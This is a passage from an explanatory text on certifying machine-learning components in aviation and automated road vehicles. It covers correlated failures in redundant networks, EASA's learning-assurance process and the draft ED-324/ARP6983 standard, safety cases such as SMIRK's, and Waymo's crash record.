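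Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how often separately trained networks fail together. If each network fails with a small probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability of about ρp + p². They trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and on CIFAR-10 photographs. Even with different training images, architectures and initial weights, the correlation was 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. When one letter-reading network was wrong, the other was wrong 62 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if their failures were independent. Using separate training images lowered the correlation somewhat, but changing the architecture made almost no difference.

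The networks' confidence did little to reveal their shared errors. Among the eighth of images on which the two networks were most confident, their failures coincided almost perfectly. Mislabelled images may explain some of this, but the pattern suggests that an uncertainty monitor will miss many of the errors that a second network also misses. These were small networks with error rates of 10 and 34 percent, so the correlation could differ in a product that fails 10 times in 10,000 demands. If it were still 0.6, a second channel would reduce failures only to 6 in 10,000.

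Much larger models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three language models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Shared errors are a problem when one language model is used to check another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. Choosing the models carefully can help. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across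 Language Models* (2026) found that groups selected for differences in how they produce text agreed on the same wrong answer less often than other equally capable groups.

Using different sensors seems to help more than using different networks. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a laser-only (LiDAR) detector on the same road scenes. Within 10 metres, the camera detector missed 18.7 percent of objects and the LiDAR detector 15.6 percent. Both missed the same object 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.9 percent if their misses were independent. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16, much lower than for the image networks but still far from zero. The figures count objects missed or badly placed in single frames, so they provide little evidence about crash rates, and they don't separate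 the effects of weather or lighting. Two sensors can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the scene. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives examples of software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before the system combines it.

Testing each channel separately does little to reduce the testing needed, because developers must also show that the channels' failures are nearly uncorrelated. About 3,700 failure-free demands per channel would support a claim that each fails at most once in 1,000 demands. Multiplying the two rates would give a joint failure rate of one in a million, but this is valid only if the correlation is around 0.001 or less. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, showing this takes about 2.7 million tests of both channels together, nearly as many as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to redundant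 versions of conventional software in 1993. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) summarises experience with such software as showing that diverse designs can bring significant gains, but usually much smaller ones than independence would predict. A certifier should therefore give credit for a second channel only to the extent that the developer has measured joint failures or removed specific shared causes.

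### People as the fallback

Many systems rely on a person to take over, and European aviation guidance classifies AI systems partly by how much authority the person keeps. A person works very differently from a neural network, so the two should be less likely to fail together, although low sun can blind a driver and a camera at once. But people need time to respond.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton measured how long 26 drivers took to resume control from an automated car in a simulator at 70 miles per hour. Drivers who had been monitoring the car took an average of 4.6 seconds, and those who had been reading took 6.1 seconds, during which a car travels about 190 metres. Some took more than 20 seconds. The drivers were under no time pressure, and people respond faster in an emergency, but a safety argument has to allow for the slow responses as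 well as the average.

People also stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the safety driver was looking at a phone until about a second before it. Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control to avoid erratic behaviour and relied on the driver as the only fallback, yet the system wasn't designed to alert the driver.

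A claim that a person will catch the model's errors needs its own evidence from tests with people who have used the system long enough to trust it. Tests with alert volunteers who expect a failure are likely to overestimate how often people catch errors.

### When there is no safe backup

Simplex works best when some simple action is always safe, but in dense traffic there may be no such action. At 30 metres per second, the braking backup from the earlier example needs 107 metres of clear road, and other drivers will fill a gap that long. Stopping in a fast lane can also cause a rear-end crash. Pulling over is safer, but the car must find the hard shoulder and the vehicles next to it, so the backup needs much of the perception it was supposed to replace. Backups can also conflict, as when an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. One experimental system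 that Hobbs and colleagues describe deals with the most urgent danger first, which can mean breaking the other limit.

Developers can sometimes restrict the operational design domain (ODD) enough for a simple backup to work, for example by limiting a shuttle to low speeds on quiet roads. Otherwise, the safety claim depends mostly on the learned model's failure rate, and developers can credit a monitor with reducing failures only by as much as tests of the whole system show.

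Medical diagnosis has the same problem, because giving no answer can delay treatment. A hospital can send a scan to a radiologist when the model's output is uncertain, but this doesn't help a patient whose cancer the model misses with high confidence. The hospital would have to follow up about 6,000 cleared patients and find no cancers that the model missed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the model is wrong on fewer than one in 2,000 of the scans it clears.

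## How aviation approves a learned component

Aviation authorities are working out how to combine tests, proofs and monitors into one approval process for learned components. Much of the European work began with two joint projects between the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs for the EU, and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds vision systems for aircraft. Between 2019 and 2021 they studied a camera system that guides landings and another that spots nearby aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting process.

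Engineers usually draw the development of aircraft systems as a V. They work down one side from requirements to code, then up the other side, testing each layer against its requirements. For learned models, EASA and Daedalean added another V to make a W. In the first half, engineers turn requirements into data and use the data to train a model, and in the second they turn the trained model into software for the aircraft's computer. EASA calls this work learning assurance, and it extends development assurance from code to data and training.

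### From requirements to a trained model

For a runway detector, engineers first decide which of the aircraft's requirements the detector has to meet. They describe the operational domain of the whole system, such as daylight landings at named airports, and a more detailed operational design domain (ODD) for the model, such as the height of the sun and the wetness of the tarmac. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of EASA's latest guidance, these descriptions serve as a proxy for traceability because engineers can check whether the model produced an answer in conditions they had declared in advance.

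The data team receives these conditions along with numerical targets, such as placing each runway corner to within 5 pixels. A poorly chosen target can go undetected through every later test. If each pixel covers 0.02 degrees, an error of 5 pixels shifts the runway sideways by about 10 metres when the aircraft is three nautical miles away, but by less than 2 metres at half a mile. A single pixel limit could therefore be too loose far from the runway or needlessly strict close to it.

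The data team next decides which images it needs. Xwing's 65 airports, four kinds of light and three states of the runway surface give 780 combinations. Thirty landings for each would make 23,400, less any for combinations that never occur, such as snow at a desert airport. This data set would be complete because it covers the whole ODD, but not representative, since it ignores how often each combination occurs. Recording 30,000 landings in ordinary service would give representative data, but only about three of them would have the one-in-10,000 glare from the earlier example. Developers need complete data to find weaknesses. To estimate a failure rate, they need representative data, or weights like those in importance sampling.

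After collecting and labelling the images, the team hands over separate sets for training, comparing versions and final testing, with records of where the images came from and how people labelled them. Consistent labelling mistakes are especially hard to catch. If the labellers always mark the edge of the white paint when the requirement means the edge of the tarmac, the model will learn the same mistake and score well on a test labelled the same way. Measuring some of the real runways would reveal the mistake. Software that helps with labelling can also introduce errors. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, says an AI tool may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but needs it if safety-related work relies on the output unchecked.

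Before training, the developer chooses the performance measures, the network designs to try, the method for choosing between them, and the hardware and software for training. Training then produces many versions, and the developer sends one of them to the next stage with its parameters fixed. If the chosen measure is an average over all images, that version may do well on clear days but badly in glare.

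The developer then runs the chosen model on the final test set and gives the safety engineers an estimate of its performance and a list of its failures. Cima and colleagues warn that testing several models on this set can invalidate the result unless the developer carefully controls how the set is used. If a developer tests one model on 30,000 approaches without a miss, it can claim with 95 percent confidence that the model misses at most one approach in 10,000. If it tests 100 versions and keeps one that passes, the same claim requires ln(20 × 100) ÷ 0.0001, or about 76,000, approaches without a miss. A certifier therefore needs to know how many versions the developer tested.

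### Why generalisation bounds are often too loose

A model generalises if it performs about as well on new cases as on the ones it learned from. A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse it can do. In one of the simplest, training picks one of M possible models using n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

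The bound includes M because it has to hold for any model that training could produce. With more models to choose from, at least one is more likely to fit the training examples by luck.

A network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln M is about 22 million. With 100,000 training images and 95 percent confidence, the square root is about 10.5. The bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most 1,050 percentage points above the training error, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100 percent. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 111 billion images, and that margin would still be 100 times the detector's target of one miss in 10,000.

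Sharper bounds take into account that training tends to find networks simpler than their number of parameters suggests. These bounds can give meaningful percentages for some networks, but proving an error rate of one in 10,000 for a large vision model is much harder.

A separate test set avoids most of the problem, because the developer has already fixed the model and M is 1. Even so, after 30,000 approaches without a miss, the formula gives a limit of 0.7 percent, while the exact calculation gives 0.01 percent. The formula is looser because it must also hold for error rates near 50 percent, where results vary most by chance. A clean final test therefore usually gives a certifier a more useful number than a general bound. Both assume that the examples are independent and that service conditions match those in the data.

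The Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) looked for practical ways to support claims about data, generalisation and robustness. Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis ran the two-year project with EU funding. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which announced the final report, the team reviewed the research, studied complex aviation examples, and identified and assessed some methods and tools. The team also turned the W-shaped process into a generic sequence of development steps.

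These results give developers checks to run, but a certifier still has to decide how much evidence is enough. To check data completeness, the developer can count the examples in each part of the ODD, but this misses the same kinds of cases as a scenario catalogue. To check robustness, it can vary the brightness, blur or camera angle of each test image and measure how far the predicted corners move, but this doesn't show how the detector handles changes the developer didn't try. In its paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA suggests asking applicants how they verified generalisation and robustness, but gives no numerical pass mark.

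### From the trained model to the aircraft

The trained model usually runs on different hardware in the aircraft than it did in training. Engineers may store its parameters as 8-bit integers, remove some of its connections or rewrite its operations to suit the new processor. They hand over the converted model with a record of each change and its effect on performance. Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that the performance guarantees still hold after this conversion. The error budget that Valot and colleagues propose is one way to meet that requirement.

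Overall accuracy can hide damage from the conversion. Suppose the trained detector misses 1 percent of runways in the glare that occurs in one of every 10,000 cases, and the converted detector misses 20 percent. The glare's contribution to the overall miss rate rises from one in a million to 20 in a million, still well below the limit of one in 10,000. The converted detector could pass the overall requirement while missing runways 20 times as often when a pilot lands into a low sun. Testing the failure cases and rare conditions again after conversion would reveal the change.

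Testers then check the converted model on the aircraft's computer. They measure its accuracy, memory use and execution time, and give the results to the engineers who integrate the model with the other systems. At 140 knots, an aircraft travels about 14 metres in 0.2 seconds, so a position estimate that arrives 0.2 seconds late is about 14 metres behind. The longest delay matters more than the average, and it can be hard to establish on a graphics processor, where many calculations access the same memory at once.

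Independent reviewers also recheck the data and training records to confirm that the developer used each data set correctly and that the data still match the requirements, which may have changed during the project. Finally, engineers test the complete system against its original requirements. The system can fail these tests even if the detector meets its own targets, for instance if the navigation software doesn't allow for the delay in the detector's output.

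Cima and colleagues report that developers have tried the W-shaped process successfully on other aviation applications. This is good evidence that companies can follow the process, but much weaker evidence that the resulting components rarely fail. Unlike DO-178C, the W-shaped process has no long service record, so the case for a component's safety has to rely more on the measured performance of the finished component.

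### EASA's levels and proposed rules

EASA classifies AI systems by how they share work and authority with people.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without direct contact with users or a link to decisions | Sorting recorded flight data in the background |
| 1 | Helps a person to take in information, analyse it or decide | Showing the pilot where the runway is |
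| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it | Steering the approach while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Landing an uncrewed cargo aircraft |

The same runway detector could be part of a system at level 1, 2 or 3. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. A level 1 display can need a high assurance level if a wrong picture could cause the pilot to fly into the ground. EASA also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, since people can trust a system too much or too little.

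EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for level 1 and 2 AI, and are partly a response to the EU's AI Act. A team at the training company CAE, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, describes them as high-level requirements that don't depend on a particular technology. A developer would still need more detailed guidance to know what evidence to produce for a runway detector.

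After its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence, EASA planned a further proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to each area of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not published its responses or the further proposal (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

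EASA sets out its more detailed thinking in non-binding concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine learning at levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds level 3, as well as reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards for its actions) and symbolic AI (which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge).

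According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 includes two ways to oversee a level 3 system. A remote person can step in when the system raises an alert, or an independent oversight system can replace human monitoring. The independent system would resemble a runtime monitor and need its own evidence. The paper also allows existing large language models, but only in less critical uses and with careful evaluation.

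A developer can apply for approval before the rules are final. EASA says in Issue 02 that it may use the concept paper in individual certification projects. It can also write special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product with features that the existing rules don't cover. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA said it was already applying the first two concept papers to certification projects in this way. The applicant and the authority must agree on what counts as sufficient evidence for each product, which makes the cost of approval hard to predict.

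In the United States, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance also favours introducing AI gradually. It distinguishes learned AI, whose parameters stay fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to change. A research report for the FAA, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), evaluates verification and validation methods, runtime monitoring and plans for handling failures. It concludes that using AI safely in critical systems will require significant advances in assurance and certification, and recommends new standards specific to AI. The FAA published it in June 2026, but the work ended in September 2024, so it is weak evidence about methods developed since then.

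### The ED-324/ARP6983 standard

Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are jointly writing the detailed standard, which EUROCAE numbers ED-324 and SAE numbers ARP6983. Their committee began work in 2019, with members from companies, authorities and universities. The two bodies want authorities to recognise the standard as a means of compliance, so that developers can show a product meets the rules by following it.

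SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the draft standard as of August 2025. The draft centres on the machine learning constituent, a bounded unit made up of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. For the runway detector, this could include the network and the software that crops and resizes each image. Engineers develop and check this unit under the new standard and continue to use existing standards for the rest of the aircraft. Including the data processing in the unit prevents a resizing mistake from being missed because two teams each thought the other was responsible for checking it.

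The August 2025 draft sets several limits:

- It covers only supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answer for each training example.
- Training has to finish before the component enters service.
- It applies up to assurance level C, or the corresponding levels for air traffic equipment on the ground.
- It leaves out information security and human factors.

Under these limits, a developer could use the standard for Xwing's detector if the aircraft's other safeguards limit the severity of a missed runway to level C, but not if the detector alone guided the landing and an error could destroy the aircraft. Even at level C, the developer would need other guidance on preventing attacks on the camera and keeping pilots from trusting the display too much.

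As of early December 2026, the standard is still a draft. EUROCAE once aimed to publish it by the end of 2025, but by August 2025 the target was June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the third quarter of 2026, and the committee's web page, *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026. The first SAE ballot alone produced about 1,800 comments, but EUROCAE reports strong agreement on the technical content since then.

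The committee could still change the scope before publication, but the main limits will probably remain because it plans to cover reinforcement learning and other techniques in a later issue. A report on what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027, and reports on human factors and information security are due at the end of 2026.

### How cautious the standard should be

SAE International and EUROCAE explain the limit at level C as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. Another reason is the time that testing would take above that level. If 100 aircraft each carried a component for eight hours a day without letting it control the flight, it would take about a year without a failure to support the rate allowed for major failures, and about 103 years to support the rate allowed for hazardous ones. Above level C, a certifier would therefore have to rely mostly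 on the development process or the surrounding system.

Learning in service is restricted because a detector that changed its parameters after each landing would soon differ from the certified version, and engineers would have to show that every change was safe. Supervised learning also makes testing simpler, because testers can compare each output with a correct answer. A system that learns to fly by collecting rewards may have several acceptable actions at each moment, so testers have to judge the whole flight.

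But excluding learned components can also lead to deaths. EASA says that some AI applications bring safety improvements that conventional methods can't. For example, Daedalean's traffic detector uses a camera, which can detect a glider that isn't broadcasting its position. Cima and colleagues chose to study it partly for its potential safety benefit and partly because such systems could make more autonomous aircraft possible. On an aircraft with no pilot, missing a glider could be catastrophic, so a detector working alone would be well beyond what the draft standard covers.

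Integrators can get around part of this limit by using a learned component alongside conventional ones, as Xwing does with satellite and radio guidance, or by adding a Safety Net where a complete decision table exists. The case for raising the limit is therefore strongest where no conventional component can do the job or check the answer, as with the glider, but the model's mistakes are also hardest to catch there.

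Proposed Issue 03 may offer a compromise. According to mefby, a system shown to make operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual. An EASA board would decide, and the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or go below a set minimum. If EASA approved the reduction for a component that would otherwise need level B, the new standard might cover it.

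Such a reduction seems reasonable for a warning system that prevents frequent accidents and rarely causes new ones, but much harder to justify when both effects are rare. Suppose a traffic detector prevents three collisions in 100 million flight hours and causes one. Detecting that net benefit would take hundreds of millions of flight hours, and the developer wants approval long before then. Mefby reports that EASA would also allow "shadow operations", in which a system collects evidence in service without acting on it. These could show how often the detector finds aircraft that pilots miss, but not how pilots would behave once they relied on it.

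The disagreement is partly about timing, since the companies that want to sell these systems are helping to write the standard. Employees of Airbus and Thales chair the EUROCAE group. Starting with fixed models at level C would produce service experience that could support a wider scope later. That experience will provide little evidence about higher levels if companies use the first components only in easy conditions or don't record the errors that a pilot or monitor corrects.

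### What developers have demonstrated

EASA has tried out parts of its guidance on several examples. Issue 02 discusses Daedalean's landing system, an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing, software that suggests radio frequencies to pilots, and image analysis to find damage during maintenance. It describes these as partial applications of the guidance, so they are useful for finding gaps in the process but are not approvals. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* also lists detecting aircraft that enter a runway by mistake, finding debris on runways and managing conflicts between drones.

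Some of these uses are much easier to approve than others. If a maintenance tool marks possible cracks on an X-ray and an inspector examines the whole image anyway, the inspector can still find a crack the tool missed. If the inspector looks only at the marked areas, safety depends on the tool. The same software therefore needs much stronger evidence in the second case, even if the airline says the inspector makes the final decision.

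At a conference in Cologne in September 2026, EASA presented ten finalists chosen from 50 entries in a competition for AI systems. One finalist, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews compare options, and the company says the pilot still makes the decisions. Another analyses safety reports, and a third helps engineers with certification paperwork. The audience chose the winners by vote, so winning does not replace a safety assessment.

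EASA's paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, from the same month, says that AI is moving from research into practical use and that developers are exploring it to assist flight crews and air traffic controllers. The paper names no learned component that EASA has approved for use in flight.

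## Safety cases and approval for automated road vehicles

Driverless cars that rely on learned models already carry paying passengers, while EASA is still writing its rules for learned components in aircraft. The maker usually writes a safety case to justify putting such a car on the road. Countries differ on whether a regulator has to accept the safety case before the car enters service.

### A safety case for pedestrian braking

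A safety case starts from a claim about the system. Engineers break the claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, and they give an argument for why the evidence is enough. Bloomfield and colleagues use the term "assumption" for a claim that nobody justifies.

Carmakers seldom publish their safety cases in full. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Its radar detects anything the car would hit within four seconds. A machine-learning model then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and a monitor rejects images unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake hard for a harmless object. The operational design domain (ODD) is limited to rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 kilometres per hour,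 with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within the ODD, the car recognises a pedestrian on a collision course in time to brake |
| Argument | If the detector misses at most 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres, and rarely misses the same person twice in half a second, the car will brake |
| Evidence | With the monitor running, the detector missed about 3 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres; in 25 simulated encounters, the car always began to brake |
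| Assumptions | Simulated images and radar signals resemble real ones; the car stays within its ODD |
| Counter-evidence | The detector and monitor missed 22 percent of partly hidden pedestrians; the car hit the pedestrian in 2 of the 25 encounters |

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a safety case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as the partly hidden pedestrians. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, SMIRK's simulator gives every pedestrian the same radar signature, so the results may not carry over to real radar. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. In the two collisions, the car began to brake as soon as the radar raised the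 alarm, so prompt recognition doesn't guarantee that the car stops in time.

An assessor should ask for a fuller explanation of one of those collisions. The pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which left about a second before impact. Hard braking for a second normally cuts a car's speed by 7 or 8 metres per second, but this car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second. The test also included only 25 encounters. Even if they were a random sample of real ones, 25 successes would show with 95 percent confidence only that the car fails to brake in less than about 11 percent of such encounters.

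Borg and colleagues published their results by group, so readers can see differences that don't appear in the averages. The monitor cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but it raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Over all distances, 92 percent of the extra misses were images of men. The overall miss rate still meets the 7 percent limit.

Another requirement was that in 99 percent of five-image sequences the detector should miss a pedestrian at most once. The results table instead gives the limit as 3 percent of sequences breaking this rule. With the monitor running, 2.3 percent broke it, which is within the 3 percent limit but doesn't meet the original requirement. Outsiders can see this discrepancy because the whole safety case was published.

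### Building the case with AMLAS

Borg and colleagues used AMLAS, a method for learned components from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide it into six stages:

1. Engineers decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements depend on the learned component.
2. They turn those requirements into measurable targets for the model.
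3. They specify what data they need, collect it and check it.
4. They train candidate models, test them and choose one.
5. They verify the chosen model on data that the developers have never seen.
6. They install the model in the vehicle and test the two together.

At the end of each stage, engineers fill in a template argument, and the completed templates form the safety case for the component. SMIRK's safety case required 34 pieces of evidence, even though its ODD is tiny. The method is mainly for supervised learning that finishes before the model enters service. It also assumes that the requirements given to the component in the first stage are correct, so engineers have to justify those in the safety case for the whole vehicle.

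The second stage is probably the hardest, because a model's test scores don't measure harm. Hawkins and colleagues note that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than misreading it as 70, although both count as one error. For pedestrians, they give an example target of 93 percent accuracy, which Borg and colleagues adopted for SMIRK after checking that it was workable. The target therefore seems to reflect what the detector could achieve, and it has no visible link to how many collisions people would tolerate. This does no harm in a simulator, but a carmaker would have to derive the target from an acceptable level of risk.

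Hawkins and colleagues want testers in the fifth stage to be more independent the more dangerous a failure would be, and to work for a different organisation when the danger is greatest.

### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Anyone writing that argument starts with the conclusion and may collect the evidence that supports it and overlook the rest, which is confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists this bias among Leveson's main objections, along with writing the case after the design is finished and treating it as paperwork.

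The usual example of a flawed safety case is the one for the British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft. One caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the safety case "riddled with errors". He also concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss, so the example also supports the idea of safety cases.

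Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection to safety cases, but reject the premise that engineers write them only at the end of development. Ladkin (2014), in a mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why, if the bias is so serious, it doesn't affect the engineers who approve parts of civil aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf. His argument looks weaker since the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, after which a congressional inquiry criticised the FAA for delegating so much of this work to Boeing's own employees.

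Others try to build doubt into the process. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Hawkins would have engineers pause each time they break down a claim, look for reasons it might be false, and deal with those before going on. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) also proposes a counter-case, a full argument that the system is unsafe. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers still describe defeaters inconsistently and have no standard way to document them, and it proposes a standard form.

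Some researchers try to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* finds little evidence that these calculations can be trusted, because their inventors usually offer one plausible example instead of an experiment.

Recording defeaters probably makes a fair-minded author more careful. It is less effective when a company badly needs approval, because the company's own staff decide which doubts to write down. A counter-case would be more convincing if it came from a team rewarded for finding faults.

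### What each road-vehicle standard adds

Four standards guide the content of a safety case for an automated car, and they deal with different ways of hitting a pedestrian.

| Standard | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2011, revised 2018) | Harm caused by faults in electronics or software | A memory error deletes a detected pedestrian |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Harm when everything works as designed | The detector doesn't recognise a person carrying a large box |
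| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety work specific to AI, including data and training | The training images include too few people carrying things |
| UL 4600 (2020) | What the safety case for a driverless car has to cover | The maker never considered people who carry things |

Under ISO 26262, engineers grade each hazard by how bad the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver could still prevent the harm. SMIRK's engineers judged a missed pedestrian to be highly controllable, because the driver can brake. That reasoning fails in a car without a driver, so the same detector needs much stronger evidence there.

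A learned model can satisfy ISO 26262 and still be dangerous, since a network that fails to detect a pedestrian may be working exactly as its developers built it. ISO 21448 addresses this danger by having engineers test the dangerous scenarios they know about, search for unknown ones, and estimate how likely the car is to encounter those that remain. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.

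ISO/PAS 8800 applies both standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full standard needs. UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, lists topics that the safety case has to address and requires an independent assessment. It also calls for makers to measure in service whether the assumptions in the case still hold. It sets no pass mark, so two companies could both follow it and accept very different risks.

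### Who has to approve the car

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles. Federal standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but not how well software drives, so a driverless car with ordinary controls needs no federal approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate problems later and order a recall, which for software usually means an update. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes involving automated cars. States can add their own conditions, and California requires permits that it can suspend. The National Academies want to move from investigating after accidents to having makers show that a system is safe enough before broad use.

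The European Union already requires a national authority to approve each type of vehicle before sale, and EU rules from 2022 extend this to fully automated ones. The authority tests the car and assesses the maker's safety argument and safety management. As adopted, the rules allowed at most 1,500 cars of each type a year. The rules give one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example of an acceptable target. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, and demonstrating that rate by driving alone would take 750 million miles without a death. Authorities therefore have to rely mostly on the rest of the safety case.

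Countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations recognise each other's approvals. The United States does not take part in this system. One UN regulation already covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's attention, and since 2023 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 kilometres per hour. A broader regulation on automated driving would require an audited safety management system, a safety case, track and road tests, and in-service reports. The UN's vehicle forum scheduled its vote for June 2026, so the regulation would come into force in early 2027 if adopted then.

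Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to authorise a vehicle before it can drive itself on the road. The Act makes a company responsible for how the vehicle drives, and sets the goal of making these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average crash rate, which includes crashes by drunk and distracted drivers. In 2025 the government said it would allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

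Advance approval lets a regulator see the maker's evidence before anyone is hurt, but the regulator can learn little from it about very rare failures. Recalls draw on experience in real traffic, but they work only if someone notices the problem and reports it truthfully.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the most such experience in the United States. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent. That implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. A count of 185 would typically vary by chance by only about 14, so the main source of doubt is the human benchmark.

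Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo (2025) uses a "dynamic benchmark", which gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury crash rate to account for crashes not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32 percent of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74 percent lower than the human benchmark. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the adjusted benchmark were more than five times too high.

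Very minor collisions are harder to compare. In an earlier version of the data, 45 percent of Waymo's reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour, and Waymo considers figures for similar collisions involving human drivers too uncertain to use.

Outside analysis also favours Waymo, but by a smaller margin. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, studied about 50 million miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026) objects in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data for automated cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

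Empty cars could also bias the comparison in Waymo's favor. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. A crash can't injure anyone inside an empty car, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one occupant. Empty cars probably explain little of the gap, because whether a crash sets off an airbag depends much less on who is aboard, and Waymo (2026) also found 82 percent fewer airbag crashes in data through March.

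The evidence on serious injuries is strong. Through March 2026, Waymo counted 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the benchmark, a 94 percent reduction that implies about 3 crashes instead of 50. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction is unlikely to be less than about 80 percent, even allowing for chance.

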